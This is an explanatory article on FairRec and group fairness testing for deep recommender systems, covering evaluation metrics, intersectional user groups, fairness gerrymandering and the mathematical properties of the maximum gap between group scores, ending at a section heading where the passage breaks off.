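# Group fairness testing for deep recommender systems when groups combine several sensitive attributes

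## Deep recommender systems and the scores that judge them

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show each user from a collection too large to browse. The items may be films, songs, products, news stories or job adverts. In a deep recommender system, a neural network ranks the items, usually by predicting how likely the user is to click on each one. Group fairness testing measures whether such a system serves some groups of users worse than others. A group might be all women, all users aged 25 to 34, or only women aged 25 to 34. The tester scores each user's recommendations, averages the scores within each group and compares the averages.

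In *FAIRREC*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Zhejiang University and Alibaba present FairRec, a method for testing the fairness of deep recommenders across combinations of sensitive attributes. They knew of no earlier method that did this. They test these systems because neural networks are opaque. In older statistical recommenders, an expert could trace how an input feature affected the output, and so could often spot unequal treatment by inspection. The internal representations of a deep network do not allow this, so its outputs have to be measured instead.

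### How a list reaches the screen

*Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (Cheng, Koc and colleagues, 2016) describes the recommender behind Google Play. The store then offered over a million apps, and its servers had to answer each request in about ten milliseconds. That was too little time to score every app, so a retrieval stage (Guo and colleagues call it the recall layer) first used learned models and hand-written rules to pick a short list of candidates. A ranking model then scored only those candidates. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes the same two stages at YouTube.

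Large platforms still work this way, often with an extra step. According to *OneTrans-V2* (2026), a paper by a ByteDance e-commerce team, retrieval selects thousands of candidates from a catalogue of around a billion items, a lightweight preliminary ranker cuts them to hundreds, and a heavier ranker fixes the final order. Some newer designs, such as OneRec, replace these stages with one model that generates recommendations directly. FairRec addresses the more traditional design, in which a network gives every candidate a click probability.

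Google's ranking model took in facts about the user (country, language, demographics), the moment (device, hour, day of the week) and the app (its age, its past statistics). The network learned an embedding, a vector of 32 numbers, for each categorical fact. It joined these vectors to the numerical inputs, about 1,200 numbers in all, and passed them through three layers to a final unit that outputs a probability. The training data, more than 500 billion examples, came from the store's logs. Each example was one showing of one app to one user, labelled 1 if the user installed it and 0 if not.

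Sensitive attributes, meaning characteristics such as gender or age across which a tester examines differences in treatment, enter at this point. Guo and colleagues write the user's feature vector as $u_i = (s_i, \hat{s}_i)$, where $s_i$ holds the sensitive attributes and $\hat{s}_i$ everything else. A model can also use attributes in combination. Cheng and colleagues ran a simple linear model, the "wide" part, beside the deep network, and fed it crossed features. Their illustration is a feature that equals 1 only for users who are both female and English-speaking. With such a feature a model can learn an adjustment for the combination that it makes for neither attribute alone. (The Google Play system itself crossed the apps a user had installed with the apps on display.)

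Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *No Bias Left Behind*, a paper on a later testing tool called FairAS, that using demographic information to personalise is common practice. Leaving this information out does not guarantee that it has no influence, because group attributes may be implicitly present in the remaining data, as Rampisela (2026) points out in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*. For instance, a history of installed apps can reveal a good deal about a person's age. FairRec needs no access to the network's weights or internal workings. The tester supplies the user and item data, and FairRec queries the recommender and scores the lists it returns. As long as the data record each user's gender, FairRec can detect a difference between men and women whether or not the network uses gender as a feature.

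The system sorts the candidates by probability and shows the $k$ highest, called the top-k list. Screens are small, and Rampisela gives 1 to 20 as the usual range for $k$. Guo and colleagues use five.

### Checking a list against past choices

The most direct way to judge a recommender is to run it on a live platform and watch what users do. Researchers without a platform rely on offline evaluation. They withhold part of a log of past choices, train the model on the rest, and check how highly it ranks the withheld choices. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, cite a count in which more than 70% of published recommender studies used this approach, and they attribute its popularity to low cost and repeatability. Offline evaluation assumes that a model which ranks withheld choices well also recommends well, but this does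 not always hold. In Google's tests, the deep network alone scored slightly below the older linear model offline, yet live users who saw its recommendations installed 2.9% more apps.

Guo and colleagues use leave-one-out evaluation. They hold out each user's last positive interaction and train on the rest. For each positive training example, they add one random item the user never interacted with as a negative example. At test time, they mix the held-out item with 49 other random items the user never interacted with, and the model ranks all 50. The top five become the user's list.

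This set-up tests only the ranking network, because a random draw replaces the retrieval stage. The task is also much easier than the real one, since a model that ordered the 50 candidates by chance would still place the held-out item in the top five for one user in ten. Sampling candidates to save time is an old practice. *Neural Hybrid Recommender* (2019) and *BCFNet* (2021) both rank against 100 sampled items per user, because ranking every item takes too long. However, *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) recounts a comparison by Krichene and Rendle, who found that sampled candidate sets gave biased evaluations compared with the full catalogue. It also cites Cañamares and Castells, who found that very small sets can lead to different conclusions, though the largest possible set was not always the best choice.

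Holding out each user's last choice (leave-one-out) also creates a timing problem. People stop using a service on different dates, so the model may be trained on what one user did in March and tested on what another did in January. Rampisela reports that recent work recommends a single cut-off date for all users. *Time to Split* (2025) compared how the same models rank under different data splits, and found only limited agreement between leave-one-out and a protocol closer to real use.

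Offline tests also normally treat any item without a recorded interaction as irrelevant, even though logs are incomplete. If one of the 49 random apps is something the woman would have loved, the model loses credit for ranking it first. Rampisela notes that this makes models look worse than they are. Such distortions would largely cancel in a comparison between groups if they affected every group alike, but the protocol does not ensure that they do.

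### Three scores for accuracy

FairRec computes five scores, three of which measure how well the list matches the user's recorded choice. Below, $r$ is the position of the held-out item, counting from the top of the list.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that an item the user wanted ranks above one the user did not. With a single held-out item among $N$ candidates it reduces to the share of the other candidates that rank below it:

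$$\mathrm{AUC}_u = \frac{N - r}{N - 1}$$

A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5 on average. Higher is better.

MRR, the mean reciprocal rank, looks only at the list on the screen. Each user's score is

$$\mathrm{RR}_u = \frac{1}{r} \ \text{ if } r \le k, \qquad \mathrm{RR}_u = 0 \ \text{ otherwise,}$$

and the "mean" in the name is the average of these scores over a set of users. Higher is again better.

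NDCG, the normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives credit for relevant items and discounts the credit as the position gets lower. In its usual form

$$\mathrm{DCG@}k = \sum_{a=1}^{k} \frac{2^{\mathrm{rel}_a} - 1}{\log_2(a+1)}, \qquad \mathrm{NDCG@}k = \frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\mathrm{IDCG@}k},$$

where $\mathrm{rel}_a$ is the relevance of the item in position $a$, and IDCG is the DCG of the best possible ordering. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. With one held-out item, relevance is 1 for that item and 0 for all others. The best ordering puts it first, so IDCG is $1/\log_2 2 = 1$, and NDCG becomes $1/\log_2(r+1)$ for an item within the list. *BCFNet* uses this simplified form.

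Suppose the held-out app is third in the woman's five-item list. Her reciprocal rank is $1/3 \approx 0.333$. Only the third position contributes to her DCG, which is $(2^1 - 1)/\log_2 4 = 0.5$, and dividing by the ideal DCG of 1 gives an NDCG of 0.5. The scores for the other positions are as follows, with AUC computed over all 50 candidates.

| Position of the held-out app | AUC | Reciprocal rank | NDCG@5 |
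|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.500 | 0.631 |
| 3 | 0.959 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.939 | 0.250 | 0.431 |
| 5 | 0.918 | 0.200 | 0.387 |
| 6 or lower | 0.898 or less | 0 | 0 |

Moving from first to fifth place lowers AUC by less than a tenth but reciprocal rank by four fifths, so a difference of 0.1 between two groups is large for AUC and modest for reciprocal rank. Guo and colleagues define AUC only in words and refer to ranks "in a recommended list", so the table's use of all 50 candidates is an interpretation.

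Their NDCG is a more serious puzzle. The printed formula has the usual form, but it replaces the relevance $\mathrm{rel}_a$ with $p(v_a)$, the model's own predicted probability for the item, so the user's actual choice plays no part. Taken literally, and if the ideal list is the same five items in order of predicted probability, the formula gives every user a score of exactly 1 because the recommender has already sorted the list that way, and the scores could never differ between groups.

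The published NDCG results do differ between groups, so the software presumably computes something else, but this does not seem to be the standard score either. For one model on a retail purchase dataset, Guo and colleagues report a difference between the best-served and worst-served groups of 0.8154 in MRR but only 0.2730 in NDCG. As the table shows, a user's standard NDCG is never below the reciprocal rank and never more than 1.94 times as large, so the difference in standard NDCG would have to be at least 0.64. The software may instead divide by the DCG of a list in which all five items are relevant, which is about 2.95. The highest possible score would then be 0.34, which would fit the reported NDCG differences, since they are roughly a third of the MRR differences on all four datasets. This is a guess from arithmetic, since Guo and colleagues describe no such step. It seems safest to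 compare FairRec's NDCG figures only with one another and not with those in other papers.

### Diversity and popularity

A list can match a user's recorded choice and still be a poor list, for example because all five items are nearly the same. FairRec's diversity score, URD, is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of items in the list:

$$\mathrm{URD}_u = 1 - \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{a<b} \mathrm{Sim}(v_a, v_b)$$

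Guo and colleagues measure similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two items share divided by the number of distinct labels they have between them. If four of the woman's five apps carry the single label "games" and the fifth carries "finance", six of the ten pairs have similarity 1 and four have similarity 0, so URD is $1 - 6/10 = 0.4$. The sum printed in *FAIRREC* runs over ordered pairs, so it counts each pair twice and would give −0.2 for this list. The formula works only if each pair counts once.

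Guo and colleagues treat higher URD as better because varied lists weaken the echo chamber, the narrowing of a person's interests through repeated exposure to similar items. But URD doesn't account for what the user likes, so adding a tax calculator to a list of games raises the score even for someone who only wants games.

The last score, URP, compares the popularity of the recommended items with the popularity of what the user chose in the past. The popularity $RP_j$ of item $j$ is its share of all interactions in the training data, as a percentage, so an app with 2,000 of a million logged installs has a popularity of 0.2%. With $rl_u$ for the recommended list and $hl_u$ for the user's history,

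$$\mathrm{URP}_u = \left| \frac{1}{|rl_u|} \sum_{j \in rl_u} RP_j - \frac{1}{|hl_u|} \sum_{j \in hl_u} RP_j \right|$$

If the woman's past installs average 0.05% and her five recommendations average 0.20%, her URP is 0.15 percentage points. URP is the only one of the five scores for which lower is better, so the group with the highest average URP is the worst served.

The URP formula in *FAIRREC* is missing its vertical bars, although the sentence introducing it calls it an absolute value. Without the bars, a user whose recommendations are 0.15 points too popular and another whose recommendations are 0.15 points too obscure average out to zero. A group made up of such pairs would then look perfectly served, when its average should be 0.15. Guo and colleagues present URP as a sign of the Matthew effect, in which popular items gain ever more exposure, and give the example of a lover of niche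 films who gets only hits. But because URP is an absolute value, a lover of hits who gets only niche films has an equally high score.

URD and URP do not use the held-out item, so unlike the accuracy scores, they do not depend on a single recorded choice. They still depend on which candidates are drawn, because the model fills the list from only 50 items, 49 of which are chosen at random.

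## Group fairness when groups combine several sensitive attributes

For a group $G$ and a metric that gives user $u$ the score $M(u)$, the group score is the average

$$m(G) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{u \in G} M(u)$$

Under the usual definition, a recommender is fair to groups of users if all the groups have about the same score. In Rampisela's example, people of different ages should get equally good recommendations. The 2022 survey *Fairness in Recommendation* separates this from item fairness, which concerns how a system treats the items it recommends. FairRec tests only user fairness.

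Guo and colleagues state the requirement more strictly, saying that groups that differ only in their sensitive attributes should receive nearly the same treatment. Their test does not quite measure this, because women and men in a log of film ratings also differ in what they watch and how much they rate, and a plain average reflects all of these differences. A lower score for women therefore shows that women get worse lists, but not that gender is the reason.

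### The contrast with individual fairness

The main alternative is individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar treatment. In a recommender, this could mean that two users with nearly the same viewing history get lists of similar quality. However, Rampisela reports that researchers have not agreed on how to measure similarity between users, and that most measures of individual fairness in recommenders leave similarity out. These measures are based only on how much quality varies across all users.

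Guo and colleagues call individual fairness "rather tricky to use" in personalised recommendation. They also reject the usual way of testing for it, which is to generate artificial cases, for instance by changing a person's recorded gender and checking whether the output changes. They want to find real users whom the system serves badly, rather than every case of discrimination a tester could construct.

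Leave-one-out evaluation adds a practical problem because it makes individual users' scores noisy. With one held-out item and a list of five, a user's reciprocal rank can take only six values. Two people with identical histories can score 1 and 0 because one next watched the film the model ranked first and the other watched something outside the list. Averaging over many users reduces this noise.

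Group definitions are also easier to check. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, point out that a tester can verify them without assuming anything about the underlying population, whereas individual definitions seem to need further assumptions. However, a group average hides differences within the group. If half of a group scores 1 and the other half 0, the group gets the same score as one in which everyone scores 0.5.

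### Counting the combinations

When a test uses several attributes, FairRec forms one group for every combination of their values. If the attributes have the value sets $X_1, X_2, \ldots, X_l$, the possible groups are the elements of the Cartesian product

$$S = X_1 \times X_2 \times \cdots \times X_l, \qquad |S| = |X_1| \cdot |X_2| \cdots |X_l|$$

Users in the same intersectional group have the same value for every attribute in the test, and each user belongs to exactly one group.

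The standard example is GroupLens' *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003). It contains a million ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that the GroupLens research lab at the University of Minnesota runs. The dataset records each user's gender (two values), age (seven bands) and occupation (21 categories), so there are $2 \times 7 \times 21 = 294$ possible groups, such as women aged 25 to 34 who work as doctors.

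The product grows much faster than the number of attributes. These are the four datasets on which Guo and colleagues tested FairRec:

| Dataset | Attributes | Possible groups | Users | Users per possible group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | gender, age, occupation | 294 | 6,040 | 20.5 |
| LFM360K (music) | gender, age, nationality | 53,058 | 260,000 | 4.9 |
| BlackFriday (retail) | gender, age, occupation, city category, years in current city, marital status | 8,820 | 5,889 | 0.7 |
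| Amazon (electronics) | number of interactions, total spending, highest price paid | 1,000 | 175,878 | 176 |

The word "intersectional" comes from Kimberlé Crenshaw's theory of intersectionality (1989). According to *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023), the theory's central claim is that a Black woman's experience of discrimination differs both from that of women in general and from that of Black people in general. For a tester, this means that a combined group's score need not follow from the scores of the groups it combines.

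### Hidden unfairness and fairness gerrymandering

Suppose a film service has 1,000 users, 250 in each of four groups, with these average NDCG scores:

| | Young | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Men | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Both genders | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The score for all women is $(250 \times 0.40 + 250 \times 0.20)/500 = 0.30$, and the same calculation gives 0.30 for men, for young users and for older users. Comparing women with men, or young users with older users, shows no difference, even though young women and older men get lists that score twice as high as those of older women and young men.

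Statisticians would call this a pure interaction. Any table of this kind, with equal group sizes, splits into four parts:

$$m_{ga} = \mu + \alpha_g + \beta_a + \gamma_{ga}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_g$ is the effect of gender $g$, $\beta_a$ is the effect of age $a$, and $\gamma_{ga}$ is the remaining effect of combining gender $g$ with age $a$. In the example, $\mu = 0.30$, the gender and age effects are all zero, and $\gamma_{ga}$ is $+0.10$ or $-0.10$. Testing one attribute at a time measures $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but not $\gamma$.

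The differences cancel exactly only because the groups are the same size, but an uneven split can also mislead. With 300 young women and 200 older women, the average for women rises to 0.32 while the average for men stays at 0.30. Women now look slightly better served, although older women still have one of the two lowest scores.

Kearns and colleagues named this problem fairness gerrymandering. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) defines political gerrymandering as drawing electoral districts so that the results look fair while one party gains a systematic advantage. Similarly, a system can look fair for each group the tester chose in advance but be badly unfair to some combination of those groups, even if nobody intends it.

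The original example is a classifier, a program that gives each person a yes or a no. Race (Black or white) and gender (male or female) are independent and evenly split in the population, and the classifier gives a yes only to Black men and white women. Half of each gender and half of each race get a yes, but no Black women do.

*Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) examines a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. The false negative rate, which is the share of passing graduates whom the model predicted would fail, was 0.6% for women and 1.7% for men, so the model seemed to favour women. But the rate was 3.9% for Black women, compared with 1.5% for white men. Across all eight combinations of race and gender, it ranged from 0.2% for Asian women to 6.5% for Black men. These rates differ by a factor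 of 27, while the rates for women and men overall differ by a factor of less than three. Some of the eight groups may be very small, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that future work add significance tests for such cases.

Recommenders also tend to show larger gaps when groups combine several attributes. Guo and colleagues found that one model's AUC on MovieLens differed by 0.0021 between women and men, but by 0.2537 between the best-served and worst-served combined groups. Part of that increase must come from chance, because an average over a handful of users varies much more than one over thousands.

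### How finely to divide

Even when groups combine several attributes, a group's average can hide differences within it. The 250 young women in the example, who average 0.40, might consist of 125 students scoring 0.60 and 125 workers scoring 0.20. A tester who adds occupation would find this difference but could still miss one that depends on country. With enough attributes, each group contains only one person.

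An imperfect recommender also cannot give every conceivable group equal quality. Kearns and colleagues note that any imperfect classifier is "unfair" to the group of people it misclassified. Similarly, the users whose held-out film missed the recommendation list form a group in which everyone scores 0. A low score for a group that the tester defined after seeing the results does not prove unfairness. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fixed class of fairly simple rules on the protected attributes can describe. They see this as a middle ground between fairness for a few broad groups and fairness for individuals.

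Choosing the rules in advance also has a drawback. Gohar and Cheng list how detailed the groups should be as an unsolved question, and warn that researchers who restrict the groups for computational convenience may repeat the gerrymandering they set out to prevent. For instance, the measure that Kearns and colleagues use multiplies each group's difference by the group's share of the population, so severe unfairness to a small minority counts for little.

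### Other uses of the word "intersectional"

So far, an intersectional group has meant a combination of user attributes. In *Intersectional Two-sided Fairness in Recommendation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead use the term for a user group paired with an item group, such as women and horror films.

Their toy example has 100 men and 100 women on a site that offers only horror and romance. Ninety men prefer horror and ten prefer romance, and the numbers are reversed for women. The system shows each user one film, horror to every man and romance to every woman. It satisfies 90% of men and 90% of women, so it is fair to users. Each genre gets 100 showings and reaches 90 of the 100 people who prefer it, so the system is also fair to items. But it shows the wrong genre to all ten women who prefer horror and all ten men who prefer romance.

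To look for this in real data, Wang and colleagues trained BPR, a classic recommendation algorithm, on 144,420 interactions between 4,403 MovieLens users and 568 films. They compared children's films with horror. Their score is a form of recall: for each user with at least one film of the genre among their withheld choices, it is the share of those films that reached the user's top 20. These are the averages over five runs:

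| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Children's films | 0.5215 | 0.4669 |
| Horror films | 0.4125 | 0.4814 |
| Both genres together | 0.5070 | 0.5018 |

Women and men get almost equal quality overall, but women who like horror get much lower quality (0.4125) than women who like children's films (0.5215, about 26% higher). A woman who likes both genres counts in both cells, so the table splits users' tastes rather than the users themselves. FairRec would average over her tastes and measure only the bottom row.

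Equalising the genres did not fully solve the problem. FairNeg, a method for making recall equal across item groups, lowered recall for children's films from 0.4440 to 0.4281 and raised it for horror from 0.4101 to 0.4266. Men's recall for children's films, already the second-lowest of the four gender-genre cells, fell to 0.4490, while their recall for horror rose to 0.4956. The difference between the best and worst cells shrank from 0.109 to 0.078, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion that existing methods do not help much seems a little harsh in this case.

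Wang and colleagues also argue that combinations of user attributes pose an easier problem, because a developer can treat the combinations as one longer list of user groups and apply existing methods. The definition does work the same way for 294 groups as for two. In practice, as they acknowledge, the longer list contains many tiny groups, and group sizes are very uneven.

In a third usage, the groups overlap. Ling and Ziani (2026), in *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups*, model a recommender whose users each belong to several base groups, defined for instance by age, region and favourite genre. They use "intersection" for the set of users who belong to exactly the same base groups. With $G$ base groups there can be up to $2^G$ intersections if the groups combine freely, as a liking for jazz and a liking for opera do. MovieLens has 30 single-attribute groups (2 genders, 7 age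 bands and 21 occupations), but each user has only one recorded value for each attribute, so only $2 \times 7 \times 21 = 294$ intersections can occur, compared with more than a billion for $2^{30}$.

Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020), in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, define a wider family that includes a group for every choice of values on any subset of the attributes. On MovieLens this gives 528 groups:

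- everyone (1 group)
- one attribute (30 groups)
- two attributes (203 groups)
- all three attributes (294 groups)

When FairRec is run with gender, age and occupation, it scores only groups defined by all three attributes. For example, it scores women aged 25 to 34 who are doctors, but it scores all women aged 25 to 34 only if the tester runs it again without occupation.

Yang and colleagues prove for classifiers that, under weak conditions, fairness across all full combinations implies fairness across the larger groups, and that the reverse does not hold. For recommenders the reason is easy to see. The score of a larger group is a weighted average of the scores of the combinations inside it:

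$$m(\text{women}) = \sum_{g \,\subset\, \text{women}} \frac{|g|}{|\text{women}|}\, m(g)$$

If every $m(g)$ equals 0.30, so does the average. The reverse does not hold, as the four-group example above shows. No real system achieves exact equality, though, so the larger groups are still worth scoring, because an average over 200 women aged 25 to 34 is far less noisy than each of 21 separate averages over about ten women.

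### Where the definition is hard to apply

Age has no natural divisions, so the tester must choose them. In the four-group example, suppose that "young" meant under 35, that half of the older users are between 35 and 44, and that everyone within a group gets recommendations of the same quality. Moving the boundary to 45 leaves the averages for older women and older men at 0.20 and 0.40, but the younger groups now average 0.33 for women and 0.27 for men. The difference between the best and worst groups is still 0.20, but the new average for younger men hides most of the disadvantage of men under 35, whose lists are as poor as those of the older women.

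Published tests vary widely in how finely they divide users. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) uses the same MovieLens data as FairRec but merges ages into three bands (18–24, 25–49, and 50 and over) and occupations into working and non-working, which leaves 12 groups instead of 294. For music listeners, it replaces country with continent and puts Antarctica in with the Americas. FairRec's 53,058 music groups equal $2 \times 111 \times 239$, which would fit two genders, 111 single years of age and 239 countries. Results from such different divisions are not comparable, even when the recommender and the metric are the same.

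Attributes can also be missing or wrong. The MovieLens users supplied their details voluntarily, and nobody checked them. GroupLens removed people without complete demographic information from an earlier dataset of 100,000 ratings, and its later release of ten million ratings has no demographic information, which is probably one reason researchers still test fairness on ratings published in 2003. Rampisela and colleagues drop minors and users who left out their gender, age or occupation. Guo and colleagues kept about 260,000 of the 360,000 listeners in the music dataset after filtering out records with missing values. People who decline to state their age may well use a service differently from those who do, and a test that omits them cannot detect whether the system serves them worse.

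The categories exclude some people. MovieLens records gender only as male or female. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a Cartesian product cannot represent partial membership, such as that of someone who identifies as multiracial. They also note that developers often leave out very small minorities, such as indigenous or trans people, or merge them with others into one broad "protected" category. Merging averages results across different groups again, which combining attributes was supposed to prevent.

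Many combinations contain no users. The BlackFriday data have 8,820 possible groups and 5,889 users, so at least 2,931 groups are empty. An empty group has no average, since $|G| = 0$, so the definition must be limited to combinations that occur in the data. Rampisela and colleagues do this explicitly. In a job recommendation dataset, three degree levels, three bands of experience and six fields of study allow 54 groups, of which 36 have any test users. Some empty combinations, such as retired people under 18, could hardly exist anywhere. Others are empty only because the sample is small, and a live platform with millions of users would fill them. A fairness result on the smaller dataset does not cover those users.

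*Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) describes the resulting dilemma. Averaging over groups gives a tester statistical power, but requiring fairness for every combination of attributes removes that power. In the job data, the median group has seven members and the smallest has one, so the smallest group's score is just that person's score.

The Amazon dataset contains no personal information about users, so Guo and colleagues used each shopper's number of interactions, total spending and highest price paid as the sensitive attributes, with ten levels for each. Grouping by behaviour is an established practice. Guo and colleagues followed Li and others, who found that an online shop's recommender served less active users significantly worse than active ones. Rampisela also mentions groups based on activity or personality.

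Still, these attributes differ from gender or age in ways that affect how to interpret a gap between groups. They come from the same purchase log that trains the model. A shopper with few purchases gives the model less to learn from, so even a careful system is likely to be less accurate for that shopper. The attributes also constrain one another. Nobody's total spending can be less than the price of their most expensive purchase, so if each level holds a tenth of the shoppers, the combination of lowest spending and highest price is almost impossible. Shoppers move between groups as they buy. Some researchers think unequal quality is acceptable here, though few people would accept it between men and women. Rampisela cites the argument that paying users should receive better recommendations than non-paying ones.

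## The maximum gap: definition and mathematical properties

A test on two groups produces one difference. MovieLens has 294 possible groups, which form 43,071 pairs, so a tester needs a rule to reduce all the differences to one number. Guo and colleagues use the largest difference.

### The formulas

They begin with the distance between two groups. If $M(u, rl_u)$ is the per-user score of the list $rl_u$ that user $u$ receives, then

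$$\mathrm{MGD}_M(G_1, G_2) = \left| \frac{1}{|G_1|} \sum_{u \in G_1} M(u, rl_u) - \frac{1}{|G_2|} \sum_{u \in G_2} M(u, rl_u) \right|$$

Each of the two averages is a group score, so this is simply $|m(G_1) - m(G_2)|$, the pairwise gap. The maximum gap, which Guo and colleagues write as UF and treat as the system's degree of unfairness, is the largest pairwise gap over all groups:

$$\mathrm{UF}_M = \max_{i,j} \mathrm{MGD}_M(G_i, G_j) = \max_G m(G) - \min_G m(G)$$

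Their definition takes the largest difference between any two group scores, while their algorithm subtracts the lowest score from the highest. The results are equal because every group score lies between the lowest and the highest, so no pair can differ by more. The subtraction takes much less computation than comparing every pair. The LFM360K music data allow 53,058 groups and so about 1.4 billion pairs, but a tester who has the group scores can find the highest and the lowest in one pass.

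In the film service with four groups, young women and older men each score 0.40, and older women and young men each score 0.20. Four of the six pairs of groups differ by 0.20 and the other two do not differ, so the maximum gap is $0.40 - 0.20 = 0.20$. If the tester groups the same users by gender alone, or by age alone, every group scores 0.30 and the maximum gap is 0.

Two groups tie for the highest score here and two for the lowest. A report that listed only one pair, such as young women and older women, would leave out the young men, whose lists are just as poor. FairRec helps by letting the tester ask for several groups at each end.

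FairRec's algorithm labels the group with the highest score as advantaged, but for URP, where lower is better, that group is the worst served. The label does not affect the size of the gap.

### Where the measure comes from

Guo and colleagues write that earlier work has "widely adopted" the maximum gap, but only one of the two papers they cite for this measures a gap between groups.

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduces Themis, a tool for testing software that makes yes-or-no decisions, and defines the maximum gap as a "group discrimination score". This extends the Calders–Verwer score, which is the difference between how often two groups receive an outcome. If a bank's program gives loans to 30% of applicants under 40 and to 40% of older ones, the Calders–Verwer score is 0.10. With more than two groups, the group discrimination score is the highest frequency minus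 the lowest. In the paper's example, a program that lends to 23% of "green" people and 65% of "purple" people scores 0.42 on race. When there are several attributes, each combination of their values counts as a group.

FairRec's formula replaces the frequency with an average of per-user scores. If each score is 1 when the held-out item appears in the list and 0 otherwise, the average is a frequency and the two formulas agree.

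The two scores differ more in the populations they cover. Galhotra and colleagues define theirs over every possible input, including applicants who do not exist. When the tester uses only some of the inputs, such as a bank's actual customers, they call the result "apparent" discrimination. FairRec's figures are of this kind because they come from users in a log. Suppose a loan program considers only income and savings, and older customers tend to have more of both. Age makes no difference to the outcome over all possible inputs, but older people get more loans among the bank's customers. The maximum gap on real users therefore includes differences that come from other characteristics correlated with the sensitive one.

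The other paper is by Perera, Aleti and colleagues (2022), in *Search-based fairness testing for regression-based machine learning systems*. They tested programs that predict how long a patient will wait in a hospital emergency department. Their measure, the fairness degree, is

$$D = \max_{i,j} |y_i - y_j|$$

where $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the predicted waits of two patients who are identical except for one sensitive attribute. At one hospital they found a fairness degree of about 45 minutes for country of birth. This is a difference between two individual predictions, with no group averages in it, and the test works by changing the sensitive attribute of an artificial patient. Guo and colleagues reject that approach for recommenders. The two measures share the idea of taking a maximum, but Perera and colleagues did not use the maximum gap.

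"Widely adopted" therefore seems too strong, at least for software testing. In *Search-Based Fairness Testing*, Mamman, Imam and colleagues (2023) reviewed 20 papers that use search algorithms to find unfair behaviour and counted two that deal with group fairness, one of which is FairRec.

Recommender research uses the same calculation under other names. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) lists it as the Min-Max Difference, but the uses it cites concern the exposure that groups of items receive and how far individual users disagree when they share one recommendation. Rampisela and colleagues call it the Range and include it among nine existing measures of fairness between groups of users.

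### The same requirement, stated for every pair

Some definitions of group fairness limit the gap between groups instead of measuring it. Wang and colleagues, who pair user groups with film genres, call a recommender $\epsilon$-fair if the scores of any two groups differ by at most $\epsilon$, a small positive number.

Every pair of groups differs by at most $\epsilon$ exactly when the maximum gap is at most $\epsilon$, because the maximum gap is the largest difference between any two groups. The maximum gap is therefore the smallest $\epsilon$ for which the system passes.

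In Wang and colleagues' MovieLens experiment, the maximum gap across the four gender-genre scores was 0.109 for BPR and 0.078 for FairNeg, so only FairNeg passes at $\epsilon = 0.08$. Wang and colleagues ask only that $\epsilon$ be "sufficiently small" and give no value. A tester can report the maximum gap before anyone has decided how large a gap is acceptable.

Limiting each group's distance from the overall average is weaker than placing the same limit on the maximum gap. In the four-group example, every group is 0.10 from the average of 0.30, so the service would meet a limit of 0.10 even though its best-served and worst-served groups are 0.20 apart. In general, if every group is within $\epsilon$ of the average, the maximum gap can be as large as $2\epsilon$.

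### What a gap of zero means

The maximum gap is the highest group score minus the lowest, so it is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all the group scores are equal.

However, groups can have equal scores and still be treated differently. Galhotra and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank that lends to a random 30% of purple applicants and to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The group discrimination score for race is 0, although the bank uses different criteria for the two races. Equal averages can also hide differences within groups, which *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* notes as a drawback of common fairness measures.

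### Two groups decide the result

The maximum gap depends only on the highest and lowest group scores. Suppose the film service's score rose from 0.20 to 0.30 for young men and fell from 0.40 to 0.30 for older men. Half the users would then be in groups at the overall average, but the maximum gap would still be 0.20, the difference between young and older women. The gap would also stay at 0.20 if the service instead raised only the older women's score to 0.40, because young men would remain at 0.20.

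Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own score, noting that the standard deviation of the frequencies would better measure how far a program is from complete fairness, whereas the range measures the difference between the two extreme groups.

The maximum gap and the standard deviation across groups can rank the same two models differently on fairness. Rampisela and colleagues tested language models as music recommenders on 29 groups of listeners. Llama-3.1-8B, with the listeners' sensitive attributes in the prompt, had a maximum gap in NDCG of 0.931, compared with 0.604 for GLM-4-9B without those attributes in the prompt. But Llama looked slightly fairer by standard deviation, at 0.140 compared with 0.149.

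### Group size plays no part

A group of three users counts as much as a group of three thousand. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, explain why a tester might want this. They criticise Kearns and colleagues for weighting each group's distance from the overall rate by the group's size. In their example, 80% of a majority group and 10% of a minority group receive a favourable outcome. If the minority makes up a share $p$ of the population, the overall rate is $0.8 - 0.7p$, and the weighted measure works out to

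$$p \cdot \big| (0.8 - 0.7p) - 0.1 \big| = 0.7\,p\,(1-p)$$

for the minority, and to the same value for the majority. When the groups are of equal size this is 0.175. When the minority is 1% of the population it is about 0.007, or 25 times smaller, although each member of the minority is treated just as badly. The maximum gap is 0.7 in both cases.

Kearns and colleagues use the weight because it lets them guarantee that a result measured on a sample will roughly hold for the population. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the weight gives up that guarantee. The maximum gap has no such guarantee, and a very small group can have an extreme score by chance.

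### The gap has the units of its score

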